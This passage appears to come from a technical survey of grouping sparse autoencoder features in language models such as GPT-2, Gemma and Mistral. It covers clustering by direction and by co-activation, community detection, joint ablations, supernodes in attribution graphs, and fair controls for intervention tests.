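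The probe was trained to find a circle, so this doesn't show that clustering finds the right plane. To test that, the researchers fitted a probe within the plane of the weekday cluster from layer 8 of Mistral. They measured the logit of the original answer minus that of the new one, so a more negative number is better.

| Probe | Used on layer 8 | Used on layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to layer 8's principal components | −2.58 | 0.03 |
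| Fitted within the cluster's plane | −2.01 | −2.32 |

The plane from the cluster worked slightly worse than the ordinary probe on its own layer, but it still worked two layers earlier, where the probe had no useful effect. This is the best evidence that clustering by direction can find something a model uses, because the SAE and the clustering used no information about the arithmetic task.

Two further experiments on Mistral suggest that the weekday circle is more than seven separate features arranged in a ring, and that the space between the days also has meaning. In the first, Engels and colleagues placed the activation at many points inside and outside the circle. The model's answer depended largely on the angle, including at points that don't correspond to any weekday. In the second, they gave the model phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In layer 30, the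 first phrase moved the activation towards Sunday and the second towards Tuesday. They report no such experiments for GPT-2.

### Keeping the links between clusters

HDBSCAN and spectral clustering assign each feature to at most one cluster, which hides relations between clusters. Yan and colleagues built a tool called SAE Semantic Explorer that keeps them. It shows a UMAP map next to a graph made with an algorithm called ball mapper:

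1. Choose a radius.
2. Pick features as centres until every feature lies within that radius of at least one centre.
3. Draw each centre's ball as a node.
4. Connect two nodes if their balls share a feature.

In the earlier example with directions at 0°, 40° and 80°, ball mapper with a radius of 0.25 in cosine distance could place one ball around the first direction and another around the third. Both balls contain the middle direction, so ball mapper shows two linked groups, whereas the threshold graph merged all three directions into one cluster. By default, the tool shrinks any ball with more than five features to keep each node small enough to read.

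Yan and colleagues used ball mapper on Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 features per layer. One node contained features for sugar, honey and bees, which linked the food features to the animal features. A chain of overlapping nodes led from mathematics to computer science. In the middle layers, UMAP showed two large clusters of everyday concepts, while ball mapper showed many smaller ones. Words and meanings were again mixed, as a search for "fox" consistently returned features about Fox News, with "wolf" as the nearest neighbour.

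The tool depends on machine-written labels, which Yan and colleagues consider its main limitation. To find the features for a concept such as "honey", it compares the word with every feature's label and keeps the features with a similarity above 0.5. A similar search for "cooking" in GPT-2 would probably miss the two features in cluster 435 whose labels mention only punctuation.

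## What appears when features are grouped by firing together?

Clustering by co-activation groups features that fire on the same tokens, and these groups can differ from those found by clustering by direction. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found a clear example in layer 0 of Gemma-2-2b, where one co-activation cluster responds to the number words from "two" to "ten". They trained a linear probe to detect the words from "one" to "ten", which gave them a general direction for number words. The feature closest to that direction, 9869, fires most strongly on "one", but it isn't in the cluster because it rarely fires with the other number features.

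Grouping features by when they fire can give different results from grouping them by direction. Related words tend to have similar directions, but a token is only one word, so features for "Monday" and "Tuesday" can have a high cosine similarity and never fire together. A feature for commas and a feature for recipes would both fire on a comma in a recipe, even if their directions are unrelated.

### How does an algorithm find communities?

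Balcells and colleagues grouped the features of all twelve layers of GPT-2 small at once. They applied community detection, a method for finding sets of nodes with many links among themselves and few to the rest of the graph, to their graph of co-firing links between neighbouring layers.

The usual score for such a grouping is modularity. *Modularity and community structure in networks* defines it, up to a constant, as the number of edges within groups minus the number one would expect from placing the edges at random. One way to write it is

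$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{L_c}{m} - \gamma\left(\frac{K_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $m$ is the number of edges in the graph, $L_c$ is the number inside community $c$, and $K_c$ is the sum of its nodes' edge counts. The resolution $\gamma$ is usually 1, and a higher value gives more communities. If the edges are weighted, for example by similarity scores, the weights replace the counts.

Two triangles joined by a single edge have seven edges. If each triangle is a community, each has $L_c = 3$ and $K_c = 7$ and contributes 3/7 − 1/4 = 0.18, so the total score is 0.36. A single community of all six nodes scores 0.

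Finding the best grouping of a large graph takes too long, so algorithms search for a good one. The popular Louvain algorithm starts with every node in its own community and moves single nodes wherever that raises the score. It then collapses each community into one node and repeats the process. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018) showed in *From Louvain to Leiden* that moving a node out of a community can leave two parts with no link between them. Once the algorithm has collapsed that community into one node, it can't separate the parts. In their tests, up to 16% of Louvain's communities were disconnected.

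Their alternative, the Leiden algorithm, adds a step before the collapse. It splits each community into single nodes, then merges only those that are well connected within the community. It collapses these smaller groups instead of whole communities, so later rounds can still separate them. Traag and colleagues prove that every community the algorithm returns is connected.

A connected community with a high modularity score may still be meaningless, because even a random network can have groupings that score well above zero. *Comparing community structure identification* gives a maximum modularity of 0.208 for a random network with 128 nodes and 1,024 links. The evidence for the GPT-2 communities therefore comes from reading their features, as Balcells and colleagues did, and not from their modularity.

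### Copies, specialists and a merger

Many of the simple communities, such as the "panic" chain, are chains of features, one per layer, that share most of their strongest tokens. Louvain also found a community of 11 features for the programming language C++.

Other communities start with a general feature and continue with more specialised ones. Feature 2/24349 fires on "evidence" in court cases, in scientific data and in discussions of what causes economic events. Later in the same community, 4/8314 fires on evidence in court. Similarly, 5/16673 detects "special" in several contexts, while 7/5871 focuses on "Special" in the titles of law enforcement officials.

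Both of these communities come from graphs whose edges measure necessity, the share of the later feature's firings on which the earlier feature also fires. Suppose the general "evidence" feature fires on 1,000 tokens, and the court feature fires on 250 of those and nowhere else. Their necessity is 1, but their Jaccard similarity is only 0.25 and their correlation is about 0.5. A graph built from Jaccard similarity or correlation would link them much more weakly, or not at all if the threshold were high.

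Within a layer, features in the same community had cosine similarities of at least 0.75, although the algorithm didn't use their directions. Balcells and colleagues describe the specialised features as detecting the same token in mutually exclusive contexts. Clustering by direction would group these features, while clustering a single layer by co-activation would tend to separate them. The cross-layer graph can join them because they share a neighbour in an earlier layer.

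GPT-2 may refine the meaning of "evidence" as it processes more of the context, but the SAEs could also produce this pattern. Bloom's training pushed harder for sparsity in the early layers, so the layer-2 dictionary may have no separate feature for court evidence. If a probe trained on the layer-2 stream could distinguish legal from scientific uses, the distinction would already be there before the specialised feature appears. Balcells and colleagues say they have no theory of how specialisation occurs.

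Balcells and colleagues ran Louvain on a graph weighted by Pearson correlation and found a community of 24 features that covers two names, "allen" and "adams". They don't explain why the two names were grouped together, but a known limitation of modularity, which Louvain maximises, could explain it. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, found that maximising modularity can fail to separate small groups in a large network, even when the groups are unambiguous.

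This could happen here because, under the formula, merging communities $a$ and $b$ raises the score whenever the total weight of the links between them exceeds $\gamma K_a K_b / 2m$. Suppose each name has a chain of 12 features, joined by 11 links of weight about 1. Then $K$ is about 22 for each chain, and a single link of weight 0.1 justifies a merger once the total weight of the graph reaches about 2,400. The pass-through links in GPT-2 alone add up to far more than that. The weak link could come from one feature that responds slightly to both names.

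If this is the explanation, switching from Louvain to Leiden wouldn't help, because the merged community has the higher score. Raising $\gamma$ might help. Traag and colleagues also describe a score without this limit, the Constant Potts Model, which requires each community to have at least a chosen density of links, whatever the size of the graph.

### How much depends on the choice of edges?

Before running either algorithm, a researcher has to choose a similarity measure, a threshold and a score to maximise, and decide whether stronger links count for more. Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that these choices affect the results, and published communities from several versions of the graph. They set similarities below 0.1 to zero. That cut-off is low enough to keep the links between general and specialised features, but also accidental ones. For example, an earlier feature that is active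 on 30% of tokens has a necessity of about 0.3 with an unrelated later feature.

Modularity also isn't designed for this kind of graph, because its random baseline allows a link between any two features, while the real graph only links features in neighbouring layers. Balcells and colleagues suggest using algorithms made for layered graphs, or a score that penalises communities with many features in the same layer. They don't report how many communities remain when the measure or threshold changes, so it is safer to treat a single community as a hypothesis to check than as a fixed part of GPT-2.

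### Correcting a label from its neighbours

The graph can help find wrong labels, a use that depends less on where a community ends. If two features fire almost identically but have very different labels, at least one label is probably wrong. GPT-3.5 labeled feature 0/60 "words related to padding or cushioning". Its neighbour 1/7834, with a correlation of 0.9907, has a label about flat objects used for writing, gaming or medical purposes. Balcells and colleagues looked at the tokens and found that 0/60 fires on the words "pad" and "pads". This also explains the neighbour's odd label, since there are writing pads, game pads and medical pads.

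In another pair, the neighbour's label was the correct one. Both features fire on "ria", but 0/134 was labelled as responding to a geographical location, while 1/24445, which has a correlation of 0.992 with it, was labelled "the term 'ria' in various contexts".

A longer chain gives more labels to compare. Three of the six labels in the "panic" chain mention panic, and the other three describe fear, alarm or urgency. Someone who read all six would probably guess the word. Disagreement between labels alone doesn't show which one is wrong, so Balcells and colleagues checked the tokens by hand. An automatic version could score each label in a chain by how well it predicts the activations of every feature in the chain, then keep the best one.

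### Clusters within one layer

Clarke and colleagues looked for co-activation within single layers of GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2b. In GPT-2, they counted a feature as active when its activation exceeded 1.5. They weighted the edge between each pair of features by the pair's Jaccard similarity, then removed weak edges, searching for a threshold at which the largest connected group had no more than 200 features. They treated the remaining connected groups as clusters and called features with no remaining edges "isolated".

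To see what a cluster represents, researchers collected tokens on which its features fire, kept only the activations of those features, and applied PCA. For several clusters, this revealed a low-dimensional space in which position has a meaning.

A cluster of eight features in layer 0 of GPT-2 covers the days of the week. Seven each fire on one day, and the eighth, 8838, is a hub that fires together with the others. PCA arranges the days in a ring, as in the clusters by direction, but here there are several concentric rings. GPT-2's vocabulary has separate tokens for "Monday" with and without a space in front. On the tokens with a space, only the feature for that day is active. On those without a space, the hub is about as active as that feature.

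The hub is easy to mistake for a second Tuesday feature when viewed by itself, because its strongest examples are mostly "Tuesday". Its role as a marker for a missing space only becomes clear from the features that fire with it. Labels based on a feature's strongest examples are especially prone to this mistake because they ignore weaker activations, such as the hub's activations on the other six days.

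Clarke and colleagues found the same problem in layer 21 of Gemma-2-2b. Three features there have "first" among their strongest examples and look redundant. Within their cluster, one fires most strongly on "first", while the other two fire about equally on all the ordinal words.

The weekday cluster, like the layer-0 compass cluster, reflects GPT-2's vocabulary rather than a computation. The same applies to other layer-0 clusters, whose hubs distinguish "ist" from "ism" or "German" from "Germans". The months also form a cluster, except for May, whose feature, 21089, is isolated.

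Two clusters from layer 8 can reflect context. One has five features that fire in the part of a social media link after the site's name, mostly on tokens of one or two characters. Four of them fire at different distances from the start of that part, so together they may encode position. The fifth mostly detects lower-case letters. Clarke and colleagues haven't yet measured how accurately the position can be recovered from these activations.

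The other cluster separates uses of "how": questions ("How did you guys meet?"), degree ("how difficult this issue is") and manner ("guidelines on how doctors can ethically use"). In less clear cases, such as "how I train you", several of its features are active at once. Clarke and colleagues suggest that this may represent the model's uncertainty between readings. The features could also be responding partly to the same surface cues, and the paper doesn't report an intervention that would distinguish these explanations.

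The clearest example of features working in combination is a cluster in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b that fires on "of" in phrases such as "one of" and "all of". One feature is always active, and others modify it. If the "some of" feature is stronger than the "all of" feature, the phrase tends to be something like "many of", and if it is weaker, something like "almost all of". The quantity therefore depends on the features' relative strengths, not just on which ones are active.

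Clarke and colleagues emphasise that most features in their clusters can still be understood separately, and even the "some of" and "all of" mixtures can be predicted from the two features' individual meanings. Their search for examples was not exhaustive. The Gemma clusters were generally less interpretable than those in GPT-2.

### What happens in larger SAEs?

Clarke and colleagues compared SAEs with 768 to 49,152 features on layer 8 of GPT-2. As the SAEs got larger, pairs of features fired together less often and the clusters shrank. Gemma-2-2b showed the same trend.

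Part of this is arithmetic, because about 30 features are active per token in the larger GPT-2 SAEs regardless of size. If an SAE becomes 16 times larger and the same number of features fire, the chance that an average pair fires together by coincidence falls by a factor of 256. It is more relevant to compare how often each pair fires together with the rate expected if its features fired independently. Some pairs in every SAE exceed that rate, but they become less common as the SAE grows. Cluster sizes are harder to compare, because the edge threshold found by the search can differ between SAEs.

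Clarke and colleagues suggest that features may fire together because the SAE is small. A small SAE might have one feature for "red" and one for "circle", both of which fire on a red circle, while a larger one could have a separate feature for "red circle". The combination might then not exist in GPT-2 itself. They expect ambiguity to behave differently, since a pun may need two meanings active at once however many features the SAE has.

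So the case against reading features one at a time is strongest for small SAEs. Bloom's SAEs have 24,576 features per layer, which is near the upper end of this range, but the clusters for links and "how" come from an SAE of that size.

### Do features that fire together point the same way?

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, tested this for an SAE with about 16,000 features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. They used a looser definition, counting two features as firing together if both fired somewhere in the same block of 256 tokens, so "Monday" and "Tuesday" features can fire together whenever a news story mentions both days. The method therefore groups features by the kind of document they appear in.

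Li and colleagues processed 50,000 documents and measured the similarity between features with the phi coefficient, which is the Pearson correlation of the yes/no values. For example, if two features each appear in 100 of 1,000 blocks and appear together in 40, phi is 0.33. If they were independent, they would appear together in about 10 blocks and phi would be 0. Spectral clustering then divided the features into a few large groups, which they call lobes, by analogy with the brain.

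Grouping the features into two lobes produced one most active on code and mathematics and another most active on English text. With three lobes, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. The code and mathematics lobe appeared with all five co-occurrence measures tested.

Li and colleagues then compared the lobes with the features' directions in two ways. They clustered the features again by cosine similarity and measured how much the two groupings had in common. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction, and tested it on features it hadn't seen. As controls, they shuffled the labels of the cosine clusters and replaced the decoder directions with random ones. The first result exceeded its control by 954 standard deviations, and the second by 74.

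Those numbers rule out coincidence, but they don't measure how closely the groupings match, because with 16,000 features even a weak relation can be many standard deviations from chance. The relation between cosine and phi was weaker in layer 0 than in layer 12. The result is also compatible with the "one" feature, because features can share a broad region of the space without firing on the same tokens. Nobody seems to have run the same test on GPT-2.

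### Comparing the words around each feature

In *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) grouped GPT-2's features by how the tokens around their firings relate to each other. They studied 2,048 features from Bloom's layer-6 SAE on about 79,000 tokens of artificial text, including code, web addresses, emails and several languages.

Each feature is represented by the 30 tokens that appear most often near its strong activations, with a link between any two that occur together at least three times. Each token gets a number based on how often it occurs with the others, which is then averaged with the numbers of the tokens linked to it over three rounds. Two features count as similar if their tokens' final numbers have similar distributions. The comparison doesn't use the words themselves, so two features with entirely different tokens can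 end up in the same cluster.

The features were divided into ten clusters, and each feature was labelled by whether its tokens are mostly symbols, letters or digits. Purity is the share of features that have their cluster's most common label. Alphabetic purity covers only the clusters whose most common label is letters.

| Features grouped by | Overall purity | Alphabetic purity |
|---|---|---|
| Token graphs | 0.760 | 0.516 |
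| Decoder cosine | 0.754 | 0 (no such cluster) |
| Token frequencies | 0.854 | 0.749 |

The graphs produced one mainly alphabetic cluster of 161 features that clustering by direction missed. But simple token frequencies did better on both measures, so Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues present the graphs as a complement to token lists.

In the clustering by direction, symbols are the most common type in all ten clusters, so its purity of 0.754 is the share of symbolic features in the sample. Putting every feature in a single cluster would give the same score. The token graphs improve on that by 0.006, or about 12 features out of 2,048. The token graphs group features differently from token frequencies, but this experiment doesn't show that the differences are meaningful.

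When Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues removed the edges, the alphabetic cluster disappeared, so it depends on how the tokens are linked. It also disappeared when they gave the edges a direction, although they based the direction on token frequency instead of word order. Purity barely changed with different random starting points for the clustering, but it ranged from 0.655 to 0.812 with different settings for building the graphs.

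They also report that the clusters stayed nearly the same on a corpus of Python code. However, the clusters could hardly have changed, because they used that corpus only to select features, which removed 18 of the 2,048, and then clustered the rest using the similarities from the original text.

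## Can groups of features serve as the nodes of a causal graph?

A node in a causal graph can be a single feature or a whole cluster of features. To test a cluster, a researcher can switch off all its members at once and measure what changes in the rest of the model. This is worth trying if SAEs split up things that the model treats as one, and they seem to do so in at least two ways.

### Splitting and absorption

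In feature splitting, a larger SAE replaces one feature with several narrower ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* cites a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger SAE, that feature split into three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

In absorption, a general feature doesn't fire on tokens where a more specific one does, as when a feature for words that start with S misses "short". The sparsity penalty favours this because one feature that points between two directions needs less total activation than two separate features, which is also why the penalty spreads directions around a circle. If the feature for "short" also covers the first letter, the SAE can leave the S feature off. The information about the first letter is still in the residual stream, but ablating the S feature on this token does nothing,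 and ablating the "short" feature removes the letter along with the word.

Both effects cast doubt on whether SAEs can find a model's basic units. The canonical-units paper calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be divided further). It tests completeness and atomicity, mainly with eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, whose sizes range from 768 to 98,304 features.

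They test completeness with SAE stitching, which adds a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one and checks the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the smaller SAE was missing that information. If it rises, the smaller SAE already had the information and now counts it twice, so the new feature should replace the old features that carry it. Features whose cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 mostly lowered the error. In the SAE with 1,536 features, 657 were below this threshold when compared with the SAE with 768, including one that fires on "make sure". Grouping can't fill this gap, because a graph built on the smaller SAE has no "make sure" features to group.

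To test whether features are atomic, the researchers trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of the larger SAEs. It describes each direction as a sum of about four of its own 2,304 features. The direction for Albert Einstein, for example, breaks down into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. We would expect absorption to leave behind a component like the capital-E feature. Given only the descriptions of a feature's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

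The meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein feature may also have a component specific to Einstein. But if the decomposition is even roughly right, this feature could belong in a group with other scientists, with Germany, or with words that start with E. A method that puts every feature in exactly one group has to choose among these, and the best choice may depend on the prompt.

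### What a joint ablation measures

Ablating one feature at a time can miss causes that back each other up. Ablating a whole group avoids this, as long as the group contains all the backups. Suppose features A and B are near-duplicates, each with an activation of 4, and a later feature's activation equals their sum, capped at 4. (Two ReLU neurons can compute this.) Ablating either A or B alone leaves the later feature's activation at 4, but ablating both reduces it to 0.

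| Removed | Sum of A and B | Later feature | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 4 | |
| A | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | −4 |

Either feature alone is enough to drive the later one to its maximum of 4, so a graph built from single ablations has no edge from A or B. The gradient also misses the dependence, because lowering the sum slightly from 8 leaves the later feature at 4. Only the joint ablation shows the dependence. Without the maximum, each single ablation would have an effect of −4 and the joint ablation −8, so single ablations would understate the dependence but still detect it.

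Grouping doesn't always help, though. If a feature has split into parts that fire on different tokens, like the letters and digits in base64, only one part is active at a time, so removing the whole group on a single token has the same effect as removing the active part. The group is still useful for drawing one graph that covers many texts.

Grouping features can also hide their effects. If one member raises a later feature by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing both leaves that feature unchanged. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports often finding neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that respond to similar inputs but push the output in opposite directions, and it treats keeping such neurons apart as one requirement for a good group.

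### Groups for countries and capitals

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, tested groups that span many layers of Gemma 2 2B. (An earlier version, *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, covered only questions about countries.) Their prompts give three examples, such as "The capital city of Peru is Lima", and end with an unfinished one, such as "The capital city of China is". They build the groups as follows:

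1. In every layer, keep the features that are among the five strongest at any token of the prompt.
2. Link two features in neighbouring layers if their activations over the prompt have a Pearson correlation above 0.9.
3. Drop features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in ordinary text.
4. Treat each set of features that are still connected as a group.

Balcells and colleagues needed 10 million tokens for their correlations, while these prompts have about 30. If two features each fire only on the word "China", their correlation over the prompt is exactly 1, even if they fire on different words in other text. The method therefore seems to group features mainly by which word of the prompt they respond to. That works well here because the country and the property in question are separate words.

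For each prompt, two or three groups typically had a much larger effect when removed than any of the others. Deng and colleagues chose among the groups partly by hand, based on how the model's answers changed. For translations and verbs, a single group wasn't enough, so they merged several to represent each word or relation. For countries and translations, they then kept only the features that recurred across prompts.

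When the China group was removed, the model answered the question about China's capital with other countries' capitals, most likely Madrid at 39%. Removing the group for "capital" left a mixture of "the", "China" and "Beijing", all at low probabilities. The model seems to have lost the information about which country was meant in the first case, and about what was being asked in the second.

Deng and colleagues also replaced one group with another. When they switched off the China group and amplified the Nigeria group in a question about China's main language, the model's top answer was "English", with a probability of 71%. When they replaced both the country group and the property group in a question about China's currency, the model produced "Abuja", Nigeria's capital. The table shows how often such replacements gave the intended answer.

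| Task | New concept | New relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| The same, with one feature per concept or relation | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For the second row, Deng and colleagues used only the feature whose removal had the largest effect. The groups did better, although the single feature was enough in most cases. They take the groups' advantage as evidence that the model spreads a concept over many features. But intervening on a group also changes more features, and the comparison has no random groups of the same size.

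The verb results suggest that some relations don't have a group of this kind. Every attempt to switch the model to antonyms or past tenses while keeping the verb failed, and removing the verb groups lowered accuracy on every task to between 63% and 73%. By contrast, removing the country groups left accuracy on other questions about countries at 100%. This suggests that reconstruction error didn't cause the changes in the country task, even though Deng and colleagues fed the SAEs' reconstructions back into the model.

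These groups behave like good nodes, but they don't yet form a causal graph. The links within each group are correlations, and the experiments measure each group's effect on the answer, not on the other groups.

### Supernodes

Anthropic's researchers measured effects between groups of features. Their attribution graphs are too large to read even after pruning, typically with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing*, 2025). The researchers therefore manually combine features that have related meanings and similar roles into "supernodes".

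Grouping features is simpler in an attribution graph than in an ablation graph, because the direct effects between features are linear. The direct effect of one group, or supernode, on another is therefore the sum of the edges between their members. If three "Texas" features contribute 2, 1 and −0.5 to the input of a "say Austin" feature, the group contributes 2.5.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. For "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", their diagram has a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin" and another from "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin". They checked these links by pushing each group's activations below zero in the real model:

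- Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital". The model named other state capitals.
- Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "Texas".
- Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model answer with something other than a capital.

The pattern is hard to explain as general damage, because each intervention affects one path but not the other. However, some of the agreement is guaranteed, because the intervention holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which forces effects on features before that layer to match the direct effects in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore consider the changes in the model's answers the most important check.

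Lindsey and colleagues chose the groups before measuring any effects, which prevents a researcher from regrouping features until the results look right. But a researcher's expectations can still shape the diagram. Anyone who reads the Dallas prompt expects a step for Texas, and with hundreds of nodes to choose from, some will probably fit. The interventions can then confirm that the Texas features matter without showing how much of the computation the diagram leaves out. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications" and saying that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

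The omitted part can be large. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) examines a handmade diagram for the same question in Gemma-2-2B. The diagram sorts 21 features into five groups, and only 30% of the influence from the prompt to the answer passes through them.

### Can an algorithm draw the groups?

The most obvious way to automate the work is to have a language model do it. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had GPT-5 mini form, name and refine the groups using short descriptions of the features in a Gemma-2-2B graph. For 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, it produced a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas. Amplifying that group made the correct answer more likely, and suppressing it made the answer less likely.

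They also compared the automatic groups with groups that people made for 15 graphs published by Hanna and colleagues. In one test, a language model reads a group's description and has to identify which of ten features belongs to the group. It succeeded 67% of the time for the human groups, 81% for automatic groups of similar size, and 22% for random ones. This test favors the automatic groups, because GPT-5 mini formed them by reading feature descriptions, which the test also uses. In the other test, which uses passages of text instead, human and automatic groups both scored about 82%.

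This saves a lot of work, but it doesn't answer the objection about expectations, because GPT-5 mini is given the prompt and the model's most likely answers, and presumably has also learned that Dallas is in Texas.

Arora and colleagues avoid this by grouping neurons without using descriptions. For each neuron, they calculate how much each word of the prompt contributes to its activation, and how much the neuron contributes to each likely answer. The similarity of two neurons is the harmonic mean of the cosines between their two pairs of profiles, with negative cosines set to zero, so it is high only if both profiles match. For example, cosines of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0.18. If the neurons push the answers in opposite directions, the second cosine is negative and the similarity is zero. Spectral clustering then forms the groups from these similarities.

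On questions about state capitals, this almost eliminated groups that mix opposing effects. With 16 groups, 0.1% of the pairs within a group were opposed on every answer, compared with 14.4% for ordinary k-means clustering. But the groups aren't clearly separated. Their silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when groups are compact and far apart, was only 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. The researchers also choose the number of groups by hand. The borders between groups are therefore partly arbitrary, even though they don't depend on anyone's expectations about Texas.

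### What would a fair test need?

To test whether a group is a good node, one should fix its members before any intervention, preferably use new prompts, and compare the group with many random groups that have the same number of features in the same layers and are about as active.

Birardi and Paulo come close to this with Gemma-2-2B. They run each feature in a graph on four or five extra prompts about the same concepts, then use fixed rules to assign it a role and a name. For example, one feature seems to respond to "is" in the Dallas prompt, but on the other prompts it fires on whatever word comes just before "capital", so it gets the label "Say (capital)". They adjusted the rules on a few pilot graphs, then froze them before running 44,596 interventions.

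Each intervention suppresses the groups for one answer and amplifies those for another, to test whether the model switches answers. The random sets have the same number of features in each layer as the groups, but their features come from outside all the labelled groups.

| Question | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
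| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a picture's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

A pair counts as a success if any of seven combinations of groups works at any of several strengths, which raises the percentages. But the random sets also got repeated attempts, so the lenient criterion doesn't explain the gap.

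More importantly, random sets are easy to beat at this task, because features with no connection to Texas will rarely make a model output "Austin". Birardi and Paulo therefore added a tougher control, which uses the most influential features in the graph regardless of their labels. It also did worse than the labelled groups on all four kinds of question. In a separate comparison, they tried to redirect 49 other states to Austin. The automatic groups succeeded for 40 states, groups people had made for the Texas side succeeded for 38, and the most influential features succeeded for at most 6.

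In three of the four domains, however, the random sets suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did. If the experiment had only removed groups and measured how much less likely the original answer became, the random sets could easily have looked better.

There is also some evidence that the borders between groups matter, not just the choice of features. Using the groups for the intermediate step and the answer, without those for the starting point, such as a city, raised the success rate by 14 to 33 percentage points. The main gap is that the controls weren't matched to the labelled features for activity. All the features in an attribution graph are active on its prompt, but the controls may have been less active than the labelled features.

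The papers that group GPT-2 small's features by direction or co-activation don't report a test like this, though someone else may have run one. Deng and colleagues avoided smaller models like GPT-2 because these mistook Lagos for Nigeria's capital and didn't follow instructions to keep their answers short. A test on GPT-2 small would therefore need a task it does well, such as closing brackets. Udell tested his bracket path on a new prompt, which meets part of the standard, but the path lacks random controls matched for activity.
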